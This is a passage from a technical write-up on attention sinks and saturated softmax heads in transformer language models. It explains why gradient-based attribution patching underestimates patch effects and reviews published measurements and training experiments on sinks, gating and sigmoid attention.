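If the starting run is at that steepest point, the linear estimate is too large instead. At a weight of 0.5, the slope is 0.25, so a rise of 10 in the score gives an estimated increase of 2.5 in the weight. The actual increase can be at most 0.5, because the weight cannot exceed 1.

From any starting weight, a large enough rise in the score makes the linear estimate impossibly large. The estimated increase is $p(1-p)D$, but the weight can gain at most $1-p$, so the estimate is impossible once $D$ exceeds $1/p$. For a starting weight of 0.5, this happens when the rise exceeds 2. For A's weight of 0.015, the rise would have to exceed about 67, so for any ordinary patch that redirects the three-token head, the estimate made at the clean prompt is too low.

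This is why estimates made at the clean prompt and at the noise prompt can disagree so much. If the two runs differ only in that A's score is 6 higher on the noise prompt, the slope of the metric starts at 0.03, climbs to 0.50 at the midpoint and falls back to 0.24 as A's score rises. The metric's actual change, 1.69, is the area under this slope curve. The noising estimate is 6 times the slope at the clean end, or 0.18. The denoising estimate uses the slope at the noise end and has a magnitude of 1.45, about eight times as large. Both gradients are correct, and the exact effects of the two patches have the same size in this example.

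Averaging the two estimates gives 0.81, still too low, and using the slope halfway along gives 2.16, too high. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify these as the trapezoid and midpoint rules for approximating an integral. They prove that, to leading order, the midpoint error is half the size of the trapezoid error and has the opposite sign. In the three-token head, the trapezoid error is −0.88 and the midpoint error is +0.46, close to that ratio. In trained models, they tested the relation at the last residual-stream vector before the output, on sets that contained each prompt pair in both directions. The errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases. At earlier layers, where the theorem does not apply, the halfway gradient was more accurate than the starting gradient at 79–86% of the sites in each of the six small models.

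Comparing the estimates from the two directions can reveal a problem, but both can be wrong even when they agree. If A's score is 10 higher on the noise prompt, the head is saturated on BOS in one run and on A in the other. The estimates are then 0.30 and 0.06, while the actual change is 1.97. Kramár and colleagues warn that the linear approximation is particularly poor when one or both ends of the patch are in a flat region. Here both ends are flat, and almost all of the effect comes from the part of the path between them, where neither gradient is taken.

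### The same scores in a longer text

How saturated a head is depends on how many tokens compete for its weight. If BOS leads each of the other $n-1$ tokens by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$p_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 7, BOS holds 98% of the attention weight among 20 tokens, 92% among 100, 52% among 1,000 and 10% among 10,000. The slope of its weight with respect to its own score rises from 0.017 at 20 tokens to 0.25 at 1,000. So with the same lead, a head can be saturated on a short prompt and nearly as responsive as it can be on a long one.

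Veličković and colleagues prove that this dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed bounds. Let $\delta$ be the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest score in a row. Every weight then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; p_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

With $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so no token can keep a constant share as the text grows. Their main theorem extends this to whole transformers. If the vocabulary is finite and the layers are continuous functions, then for any positive temperature and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a length at which every weight in the head is below $\epsilon$. The proof shows that the scores have fixed bounds, because a finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors, each feedforward layer maps a bounded set to another bounded set, and attention only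 averages vectors that are already bounded. The first inequality then gives the theorem.

The theorem guarantees that such a length exists, but it may be far longer than any text a model reads, because the bound grows exponentially with the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. At a spread of 5.69 and the usual temperature of 1, no token among 4,000 could receive more than about 7% of the weight. A weight of 98% would need a spread of at least 12.2, which only some heads reached. One file is a small sample, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that heads in general are saturated on long texts.

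Training may help keep the spread of scores moderate. Once a head's attention weights are concentrated enough, the gradient that would push the other scores further down vanishes. The small score gradient that misleads attribution patching would then also limit how saturated a head becomes.

Their experiment with a single attention head shows that dilution lowers accuracy. The head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, but fell to 70.1% at 512 and 12.4% at 16,384. Sharpening the weights with a temperature that adapted to their spread raised accuracy only to 72.5% at 512 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

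*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that when some tokens share a high score and the rest share a low one, the gap between the two scores must grow with the logarithm of the sequence length for the high-scoring group to keep a fixed share of the attention weight. In the example with one leading token, that token needs a lead of 6.8 to keep 98% of the weight among 20 tokens, and a lead of 10.8 among 1,000.

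In real texts, however, competitors rarely all trail the highest score by the same distance, and those far below it hardly matter. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, therefore count how many tokens lie within each distance of the highest score. Each token enters the softmax sum with a factor of $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so a thousand tokens that trail by 15 together contribute less than one that trails by 7. If BOS leads 19 tokens by 7 and another 980 by 15, it still holds 98% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. Saturation thus depends on the distribution of scores near the top as well as on length.

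Some long-context models counteract dilution by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the length $n$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that the critical size of this factor is $\log n$ in a simplified model. A much smaller factor makes all tokens collapse to a single direction, and a much larger one reduces attention to each token keeping its own content. Hayase and Karakida's account implies that the right factor depends on the scores, and their experiments support this. With factors of the form $(\log n)^{\xi}$ in Qwen-7B-Chat, predictions on texts longer than its training window were best when $\xi$ was between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own factors, the best fit had $\xi$ of 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the exponent, such a factor widens every gap between scores, so it can restore saturation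 at lengths where an ordinary softmax would lose it.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to read a collection of documents and output the code of the relevant one. They isolated the relevant document's contribution to the attention output in layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of the code. The size of that contribution relative to the whole output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, while the whole output shrank by 36%. With 10,000 documents, nearly all of what the layer added to the residual stream came from irrelevant documents.

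Competition was only part of the cause, because the relevant document's own scores also fell. At least one head in the layer scored it highest for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. Still, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a version that multiplied the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents, and accuracy on one benchmark of 10,000 documents rose from 0.5% to 56.8%. This is good evidence that dilution mattered, even though the relevant document's share of the attention weight in layer 19 stayed at about 2% on another benchmark of that size.

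A longer text makes attribution patching more accurate for some patches but not for others. Suppose BOS again has a lead of 7, and a patch raises the scores of all the other tokens by 1. Among 20 tokens, BOS's weight falls by 0.028, and the linear estimate is 0.017. Among 1,000, it falls by 0.236, and the estimate of 0.249 is nearly right. If the patch instead raises the score of one other token by 10, that token's weight goes from 0.0009 to 0.95 among 20 tokens, and from 0.0005 to 0.91 among 1,000. The linear estimates of the increase are 0.009 and 0.005, too low by factors of about 100 and 190. The sink is no longer saturated in the longer text, but the raised token starts with even less weight, so its slope is smaller. Attribution patching can therefore give a false negative when a patch moves the head's attention to one token in a long text, even if attention on the clean prompt is widely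 spread.

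## What attention sinks look like in trained models

The softmax formula describes how a saturated head behaves, but we have to measure a trained model to know how many of its heads are saturated. Most published measurements are of attention sinks, which are weaker evidence of saturation than they may seem.

### A collapse when the first tokens leave the cache

A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation the cache takes up too much memory, and one way to shrink it is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions collapse once the first tokens leave the cache. The paper reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a book of 65,000 tokens. With the 1,024 most recent tokens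 in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, about as uncertain as a guess among 5,158 equally likely tokens. With the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, its perplexity was 5.40.

When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, so these tokens matter mainly because of their position, not their content. They named such tokens attention sinks, though others had seen the pattern earlier. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* cites papers from 2019 that called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

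Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention maps of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Heads in the first two layers attended mostly to recent tokens, and heads in all later layers attended heavily to the first token. The pattern held in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first two layers, the last token often placed more than half of its attention weight on the first token.

The severity of the collapse depends on the model. Without the first tokens, perplexity rose from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and to 22 in Pythia-12B, but from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B. Keeping a single first token was enough to restore perplexity to roughly its original level in all three. Llama-2-7B needed more than one. Its perplexity was 3,360 with none of the first tokens, 11.9 with one, 10.5 with two and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their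 training texts don't begin with a fixed token, but in their results only the Llama model clearly does so.

They trace the sink to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head whose query matches nothing in the text still has to put its weight somewhere. Training can easily settle on the first token because every later position can attend to it. When that token leaves the cache, the softmax sum loses its largest term and all the other weights grow. In the three-token head, dropping BOS would raise A's weight from 0.015 to 0.75, B's from 0.005 to 0.25, and the metric from 0.025 to 1.25.

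Dropping a token is equivalent to lowering its attention score to minus infinity, and a gradient at the original scores cannot predict the effect of such a large change. The perplexities show that dropping the token greatly affects some models, but they don't show how many heads were saturated, because every head loses the token at once. Even an unsaturated head with 60% of its weight on BOS would be disturbed, since its other weights would grow by a factor of 2.5.

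### Counting sink heads

To compare models, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* turned the attention maps into a number. For each head $h$, take the weight $a_{i1}$ that each position $i$ gives to the first token and average it over a text of $T$ tokens. The sink rate is the share of the model's $N$ heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}^{(h)}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\alpha_h > \epsilon]$$

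The paper uses $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. It acknowledges that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and chooses 0.3 because that value is fairly strict but not very sensitive to text length. A head that attended uniformly to all available tokens would average about 0.07 at this length.

By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads, as are 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. The rate for LLaMA3-8B is still 91% on random tokens. It falls to zero when the text is one token repeated 64 times, because every position has the same internal state as the first and the attention spreads over all of them.

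*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also uses a threshold of 0.3 in most of its experiments, but raises it to 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family. On the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, the sink rate was 46.0% in the 8B model, 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. These figures are shares of heads, although the introduction describes the last one as almost 80% of the attention going to BOS. If 78.3% of heads give BOS an average weight above 0.8, the average over the whole model could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.96.

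More recent papers often report average weights without a threshold. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured an average of 0.563 over eight of the twelve layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 texts of 40 tokens. The average covers only the second half of each text, because early positions have few other tokens to attend to. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

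*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scored every head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average attention weight on the BOS token. High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers, though some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B also had them.

Some of the newest models use softmax attention in fewer layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 uses it in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which has no softmax to saturate.

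### Why a sink head need not be saturated

A head that gives BOS 30% of its weight at every position is right at the usual threshold for a sink head, but small changes in its scores still move its attention. The softmax slope $p(1-p)$ at a weight of 0.3 is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25. At a weight of 0.8, the slope is still 0.16, about eight times the slope for BOS in the three-token head.

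A head's average weight also hides how that weight varies from position to position. If the weights $p_i$ on the first token have mean $m$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i(1-p_i) = m(1-m) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The average slope is at most $m(1-m)$, which it reaches when the weight is the same at every position. It is zero if, at each position, the head puts all or none of its weight on the first token. Suppose one head gives the first token a weight of 0.3 at every position, and another gives it a weight of 1 at 30% of positions and 0 at the rest, where it attends entirely to one other token. Both heads have the same sink score, but the second is saturated at every position, while the first is not saturated at any.

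| Average weight on the first token | Where it comes from | Highest possible average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Usual threshold for a sink head | 0.21 |
| 0.47 | 15-billion-parameter model, all layers | 0.25 |
| 0.56 | GPT-2, eight layers | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | Threshold used for Llama 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | BOS in the three-token head | 0.02 |

The lowest possible average slope is zero in every row, so a sink rate is not a count of saturated heads and can't be converted into one. LLaMA3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are different versions of a model, but if they behave alike, the rates of 99% at a threshold of 0.3 and 46% at 0.8 mean that about half of the heads fall between the two thresholds. Those heads could be anything from highly responsive to fully saturated. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would select only heads with an average slope below 0.02, but it would miss heads that are saturated on BOS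 at only some positions, or on other tokens.

To count saturated heads, researchers would have to report the distribution of $p(1-p)$ by head and position. A single average over positions isn't enough, since the answer that a patching study measures often depends mainly on what a few heads do at the last position. The slope for the first token isn't enough either. If a head splits its weight equally between two names and gives none to BOS, the slope for BOS is zero, but the head is as responsive as a head can be between two tokens. Adding up the slopes for all the tokens in a row solves this:

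$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This sum is zero only when the pattern is exactly one-hot, and it can be computed from the attention weights of a single forward pass. It is 0.039 in the three-token head, compared with 0.5 in the head that splits its weight between two names. The prompts should be those from the patching study, or at least the same length, because the same lead in attention score saturates a head in a short text but not in a long one.

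Rizwan and colleagues report attention entropy alongside the average weight on the first token. Entropy is near zero when a head puts almost all its weight on any single token, so it comes closer to measuring saturation than the first-token weight does. But they average entropy over all heads and positions, so a moderate average could come from a mix of saturated and widely spread attention rows.

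### Heads that rest on the sink and leave it

A saturated sink head matters for attribution patching only if some other input would make it attend elsewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* offers an account of why heads rest on the sink by default. Each attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers too much mixing would make them all alike. A head that attends to BOS adds little from other tokens and so slows the mixing down. The argument rests on a bound on how sensitive token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers is to the input vector of token $i$:

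$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Here each $\bar a$ is the attention weight of one step along a path, summed over the heads in that layer, with an extra term for the residual connection, and $C$ is a constant. Attention to BOS reduces the weights of steps between other tokens. But the derivation treats queries and keys as independent of the values, so it leaves out the derivative through the softmax. It describes how a disturbance spreads when attention weights stay fixed, and does not cover a patch that changes where a head attends.

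An experiment on Gemma 7B fits this account: changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare altered the other tokens' vectors much more when BOS was absent. This isn't a clean test of mixing, because a model that has learned to rely on BOS may also work badly without it. The larger Llama 3.1 models have higher sink rates, which also fits the account, but the comparison covers only three models.

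The same paper examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to BOS unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it attends sharply to the apostrophe. The head's value vector is shortest at BOS and longest at the apostrophe, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream by default and makes a large update after an apostrophe.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that concentrates its attention on the sink token in Wikipedia articles but attends to other tokens in GitHub code. Removing a head of this kind has no effect on the model's performance in some contexts and causes a large drop in others.

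Sok and colleagues removed single heads from models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing heads with high BOS scores made almost no difference, so they conclude that these heads are largely redundant. This result is useful for compressing a model but provides little evidence about patching, because removing a head tests only what it contributes while it attends mostly to BOS. Removing the three-token head would change the metric by 0.025, but a noise query that raises A's score by 6 would change the metric by 1.69. Removal and attribution patching can therefore miss the same head.

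Removing many sink heads together does reduce performance in some models. Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 25%, starting with the highest BOS scores. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524 and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Pruning Gemma-3-4B by 12.5% had a much smaller effect, lowering average accuracy from 0.648 to 0.641. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses value vectors and head outputs as well as attention weights to look for inactive heads, which helps to find heads that contribute little on a given text. Finding out what a head would contribute if it attended elsewhere still requires changing its queries or keys.

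### Large activations and small values

Sinks usually come with a few extremely large entries in the first token's residual-stream vector, known as massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a small number of early feedforward layers. Normalisation then turns the vectors of all tokens with massive activations into nearly the same sparse vector, so their keys hardly vary between prompts. Heads whose queries align with those keys consistently give these tokens higher scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens. The key gets high scores because it points in a similar direction to the queries, and because the value is short, the head writes little when it attends to that token. In the score-gradient formula, the contribution of BOS tends to be close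 to zero, while other tokens can have large contributions of either sign. Moving weight from BOS to a token with a large contribution can then change the metric a lot.

One forum post tests this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by making small changes to the first token's vector. That vector has an entry of about 3,000 in one dimension, roughly a hundred times larger than typical entries at later tokens. Raising this entry by a small fixed step after normalisation increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of the combinations of head and position from layer 4 to layer 11. Lowering it by the same amount had the opposite effect.

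This was an informal experiment on one short prompt, and the 99.9% figure reflects only the direction of each change. A softmax weight below 1 rises whenever its score does, even if only by a millionth, so a saturated head would count the same as a responsive one. The result shows that nearly all the queries align with the large entry, but not how far attention moved.

Ran-Milo and colleagues intervened more strongly and on more texts. When they zeroed the key weights applied to the three dimensions with the largest activations, the average attention weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367. Zeroing the weights for three random dimensions had no effect. Erasing the first token's embedding left the average at 0.561, but replacing its position vector with that of the second position reduced it to 0.017. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position and hardly at all on the token,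 which is consistent with the line-break test in Llama-2-13B.

One explanation for much of the sink in GPT-2 is the query bias, a constant the model adds to every query. The bias has a large dot product with the first token's key, and because it is the same at every position and in every prompt, it raises the first token's score by the same amount everywhere. Setting the bias to zero reduced the average weight on the first token to 0.251. Patching a query doesn't change this part of the score, so it can move attention only through the part that depends on the text. Many other architectures form sinks without a query bias, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

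### Which patches can redirect a sink head

The key and value at BOS are the same in both prompts, so an estimate of zero for patching them is correct. The zero means only that BOS doesn't carry the difference between the prompts, and BOS may still be important to the model. The same is true of every token before the prompts first differ. In the Barcelona and Beijing pair, the queries, keys and values can change only from the city name onwards.

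| Patch | Effect on a head that rests on BOS | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Key or value at BOS | None | Zero, which is correct |
| Query at a later position | Can move the weight to any token that position can attend to | Close to zero if the head is saturated, even if the effect is large |
| Key at a later token | Can draw weight to that token | Close to zero if the head is saturated, even if the effect is large |
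| Value at a later token | Small, because the token has little weight | Small, and accurate up to the head's output |

The gradient-based estimate can fail for query and key patches, which can change where the head attends. It is reliable for the value patch because the head's output is linear in the values.

Whether patching the query or the key changes a head's attention depends on where the head gets its information. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, where the query at each token depends only on that token. If the noise prompt has an apostrophe where the clean prompt has another token, and the next token is the same in both, then the query at that next token is identical in the two runs and patching it does nothing. The head can respond only to the apostrophe's key. For a head in a later layer, patching the query could also change its attention, because earlier layers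 may already have copied information about the apostrophe to the next position. A study that patches only queries would miss heads like the apostrophe head.

In models without a BOS token, the sink is an ordinary word that may differ between the prompts. Patching its key can then have some effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that such keys are nearly the same in all prompts, which suggests that the effect would usually be small.

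Sinks later in the text may behave differently. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) detected no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1-8B, 829 in Qwen3-8B and 203,789 in Qwen3-32B, compared with 500 primary sinks in each model. If a token acts as a sink in only one of the two prompts, patching its key could shift attention weight away from it or toward it in several heads, and a sink score for the first token alone would not detect this.

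*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lifted the causal mask for BOS in one layer, so that BOS could attend to the whole prompt and carry information about it into later layers. Attention then shifted from BOS towards tokens with content. In such a model, the keys and values at BOS after that layer would depend on the prompt, so a patching study would have to include them.

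## Training experiments that remove or replace the sink

Comparing finished models can't show what makes a sink form, because they differ in too many ways. Several groups have therefore trained models that differ in one choice at a time, including some whose attention doesn't need a sink. A model without sinks might also lack the saturated heads that mislead attribution patching, though not necessarily.

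### When sinks form

The broadest set of runs comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Its default model has about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and trains for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. The sink appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grows. By the end of training, 18.2% of heads give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3.

Some optimisation settings change this figure a lot. With a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many steps, the sink rate fell to 6.3%, although the validation loss improved from 3.73 to 3.67. A stronger sink therefore does not always mean a better model. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate to 41.1% at a slightly worse loss of 3.80. A weight decay of 5 removed the sink but also ruined the model. Batch size made almost no difference.

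In models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1%. The paper attributes this to the small amount of data, not to overfitting. But both models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is when the sink appears in the default run, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes well.

The architecture mattered less, since sinks formed with six ways of handling position, including no encoding, and with different activation functions, numbers of heads and placements of normalisation. Ran-Milo and colleagues likewise found that no single component behind GPT-2's sink, such as its query bias, is essential, because models that lack any one of these components still form sinks.

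Training on longer sequences leads to more attention sinks. In models of about 120 million parameters, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found almost no sinks at a training length of 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths, though validation losses were similar. This fits the paper's argument that sinks limit how much tokens mix.

### Giving the sink a fixed place

The training data determine which token becomes the sink. When the first token of every training sequence was random, the sink rate in the 60-million-parameter model rose to 27.0%. When the first two tokens were random, most of the sink moved to the second. Putting the same token first in every sequence raised the rate to 74.1%, and putting it second or third moved the sink to that position, with rates of about 69% and 70%.

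*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compared ways of packing documents into training sequences, using 120-million-parameter models and 30 billion tokens. Without a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the sink rate was 65.1% and the validation loss was 2.69. With BOS always first, the sink rate was 90.8% and the loss was the same. Removing BOS at inference from the input of the model trained with BOS first cut the sink rate to 0.05% but raised the loss to 7.56, an increase in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

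Other packing choices also changed the sink without changing the loss much. When tokens could attend only within their own document and the data had no BOS, the sink rate was 28.2% and the loss was 2.67. With BOS before each document, the sink rate was 83.3% and the loss was again 2.67. This second model had also learned to handle text without BOS, where its sink rate was 50.2% and its loss was 2.68.

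Deleting BOS from a model that always had it in training is therefore a poor way to study attribution without sinks. Doing so removes the sink, but also most of the model's ability to predict text and probably any behaviour worth patching. A fair comparison needs a model that learned to work without a sink.

Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters for 143,000 steps, one of them with an extra learnable token at the start of every sequence to serve as the sink. The two had similar training losses and similar accuracy on seven benchmarks. With the sink token and the 1,023 most recent tokens in its cache, the sink-token model had a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model needed the first two tokens of the sequence in its cache to reach 18.05. With no initial tokens in the cache, perplexity was 27.9 for the ordinary model and 1,235 for the sink-token model. The dedicated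 sink therefore made the model depend more heavily on a single token.

### Sinks as key biases

A learnable token supplies a key and a value, and the model could need either one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested them separately by adding learnable vectors directly to each head. It also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 from its own score.

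| Attention design | Sink rate on the first token | Sink rate on the added token or key | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Learnable sink token | 0% | 74.1% | 3.72 |
| Learnable key and value | 0.04% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Learnable key, value of zero | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Learnable value only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |
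| Sigmoid, no rescaling | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

An added key with a zero value vector absorbs the whole sink, while an added value without a key leaves the sink on the first token. The sink therefore acts like a key bias, taking up attention weight without necessarily adding anything to the output. Even a key with one learnable dimension attracted a sink in 32% of heads. However, the value has to stay small. Fixing it to a vector of length 20 along one dimension reduced the sink rate on the added key to 1.5% and raised the first token's rate to 25.9%.

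The third column matters most for attribution. Adding the key removed the sink from the first token, but four times as many heads had a sink on the added key as had one on the first token in the default model. If attention in these heads is close to one-hot, adding the key made saturation more common.

### Attention that need not sum to one

The sigmoid runs suggest that the sink arises because attention weights must sum to one. The sink nearly vanished without this requirement and returned when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate also fell, from 45.1% with softmax to 2.5% with unnormalised sigmoid attention, while validation loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). The paper computes the sink rate for sigmoid heads by dividing each weight by the total for its row, so the rate measures how a head divides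 its attention but not how much it attends in total.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by proof, for a task in which the model must act only at a trigger token. A single-layer softmax model with low loss must attend strongly to a sink at every other position. In the trained model, the first token got nearly all the attention at those positions, with negligible variation over 1,000 test examples. The head stays in this saturated state until a trigger arrives, so it is the kind of head that attribution patching can miss. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, solved the task about as well while putting almost no attention on the first token.

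Large models have mostly kept the softmax but relaxed the constraint that attention weights sum to one. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term $e^b$, where each head has its own $b$. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the weight assigned to this term without rescaling the rest. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

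Neither version removes the sink completely. Xiao and colleagues trained a third model with Miller's constant, and it still needed the first four tokens in its cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) compared several designs in 340-million-parameter models after 10,000 training steps. The sink rate was 34.9% with softmax, 16.4% with Miller's constant and 8.8% with the learned term. One likely reason the constant reduced the rate less than the learned term is that a constant of 1 has a fixed score of 0. To leave 98% of the weight on it in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head must push the real scores down to about −10.8. With the learned term, $b$ can rise instead.

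*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still observed BOS sinks in gpt-oss-20b, especially in its middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that the model keeps using BOS to write a constant into the residual stream because the learned term has no value vector. But the learnable key in the 60-million-parameter model had a value of zero, so it could not write a constant either, and it still took over the whole sink. Another possible explanation is that a key's score varies with the query, while $b$ is the same for every query. No experiment separates these explanations at the size of gpt-oss.

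### Gates on the attention output

A gate can keep a head from adding anything to the residual stream, wherever the head attends. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid of the current position's residual-stream vector. They trained variants of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and measured the average attention weight on the first token.

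| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each dimension of each head | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| On the values, before attention | 0.22 | 29.7% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Learned but the same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The two gates that nearly remove the sink can close for a single head at a single position. A gate on the values cannot depend on the query, and a gate whose output always stays above 0.5 can never close. This supports the idea that softmax heads use the sink to write nothing, since the model stops needing the sink only when it has another way to write nothing. The value gate also cut the largest activations from about 1,053 to 125 but left much of the sink in place, so a sink does not require massive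 activations.

*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 47% to 4%, and a gated model in Zuhri and colleagues' short runs had a sink rate of 2.0%. But saturation doesn't necessarily fall along with attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues found that the gate in the last layer of their model strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

### Whether removing the sink restores linearity

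The studies by Qiu, Zuhri and their colleagues and the experiments with key biases and sigmoid attention measured sinks, activations, loss and benchmark scores. None of them compared a gradient estimate with an exact patch in a sink-free model. The formulas still show where that linear estimate would fail.

**A learned term in the denominator.** The attention weights of the real tokens become

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

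The derivative is still $p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$, so a real token's weight has the same slope as before, $p_j(1-p_j)$, with respect to its own score. The score gradient is also still $p_j(c_j - \bar c)$, because the discarded share adds nothing to the mean contribution $\bar c$.

Suppose a learned term with 98% of the weight replaces BOS in the three-token head. Nothing changes for A and B, because BOS contributed zero to the metric. The head no longer has a sink on any token, but when A's score rises by 6, the linear estimate of the change in the metric is still 0.18 and the actual change is still 1.69.

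The discarded share can also hide the saturation. The measure $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$ gives 0.9998 if the sum covers only A and B, as if attention were widely spread. Including the discarded 98% gives the correct value of 0.039.

A new query does act differently here, because it cannot change $b$. In the original head, the noise query lowered the BOS score by 2 and raised A's by 4, which increased the metric by 1.68. With the learned term, its only effect is to raise A's score by 4, and the metric increases by 0.88. The linear estimate is 0.12, which is still far too low.

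**Sigmoid attention.** Each weight depends only on its own score, so the score gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = c_j\,\sigma(s_j)\,(1 - \sigma(s_j))$$

Replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention removes attention self-repair within the head, because lowering one token's score no longer moves weight to another token. Two tokens with weights of 0.5 and contributions of 1 have score gradients of 0.25 under sigmoid attention, instead of zero under softmax.

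But the sigmoid is flat where its output is near zero. Each weight follows the same logistic curve as a softmax weight does when only its own score changes, so if A starts with a weight of 0.015, the linear estimate is too low by the same amount as before. A sigmoid head that writes nothing typically has all its weights near zero, so it is in the flat region at every token.

Functions that return exact zeros can make the estimate worse. ReLU attention has no slope at all below a score of zero. Softpick, the function that Zuhri and colleagues propose, is

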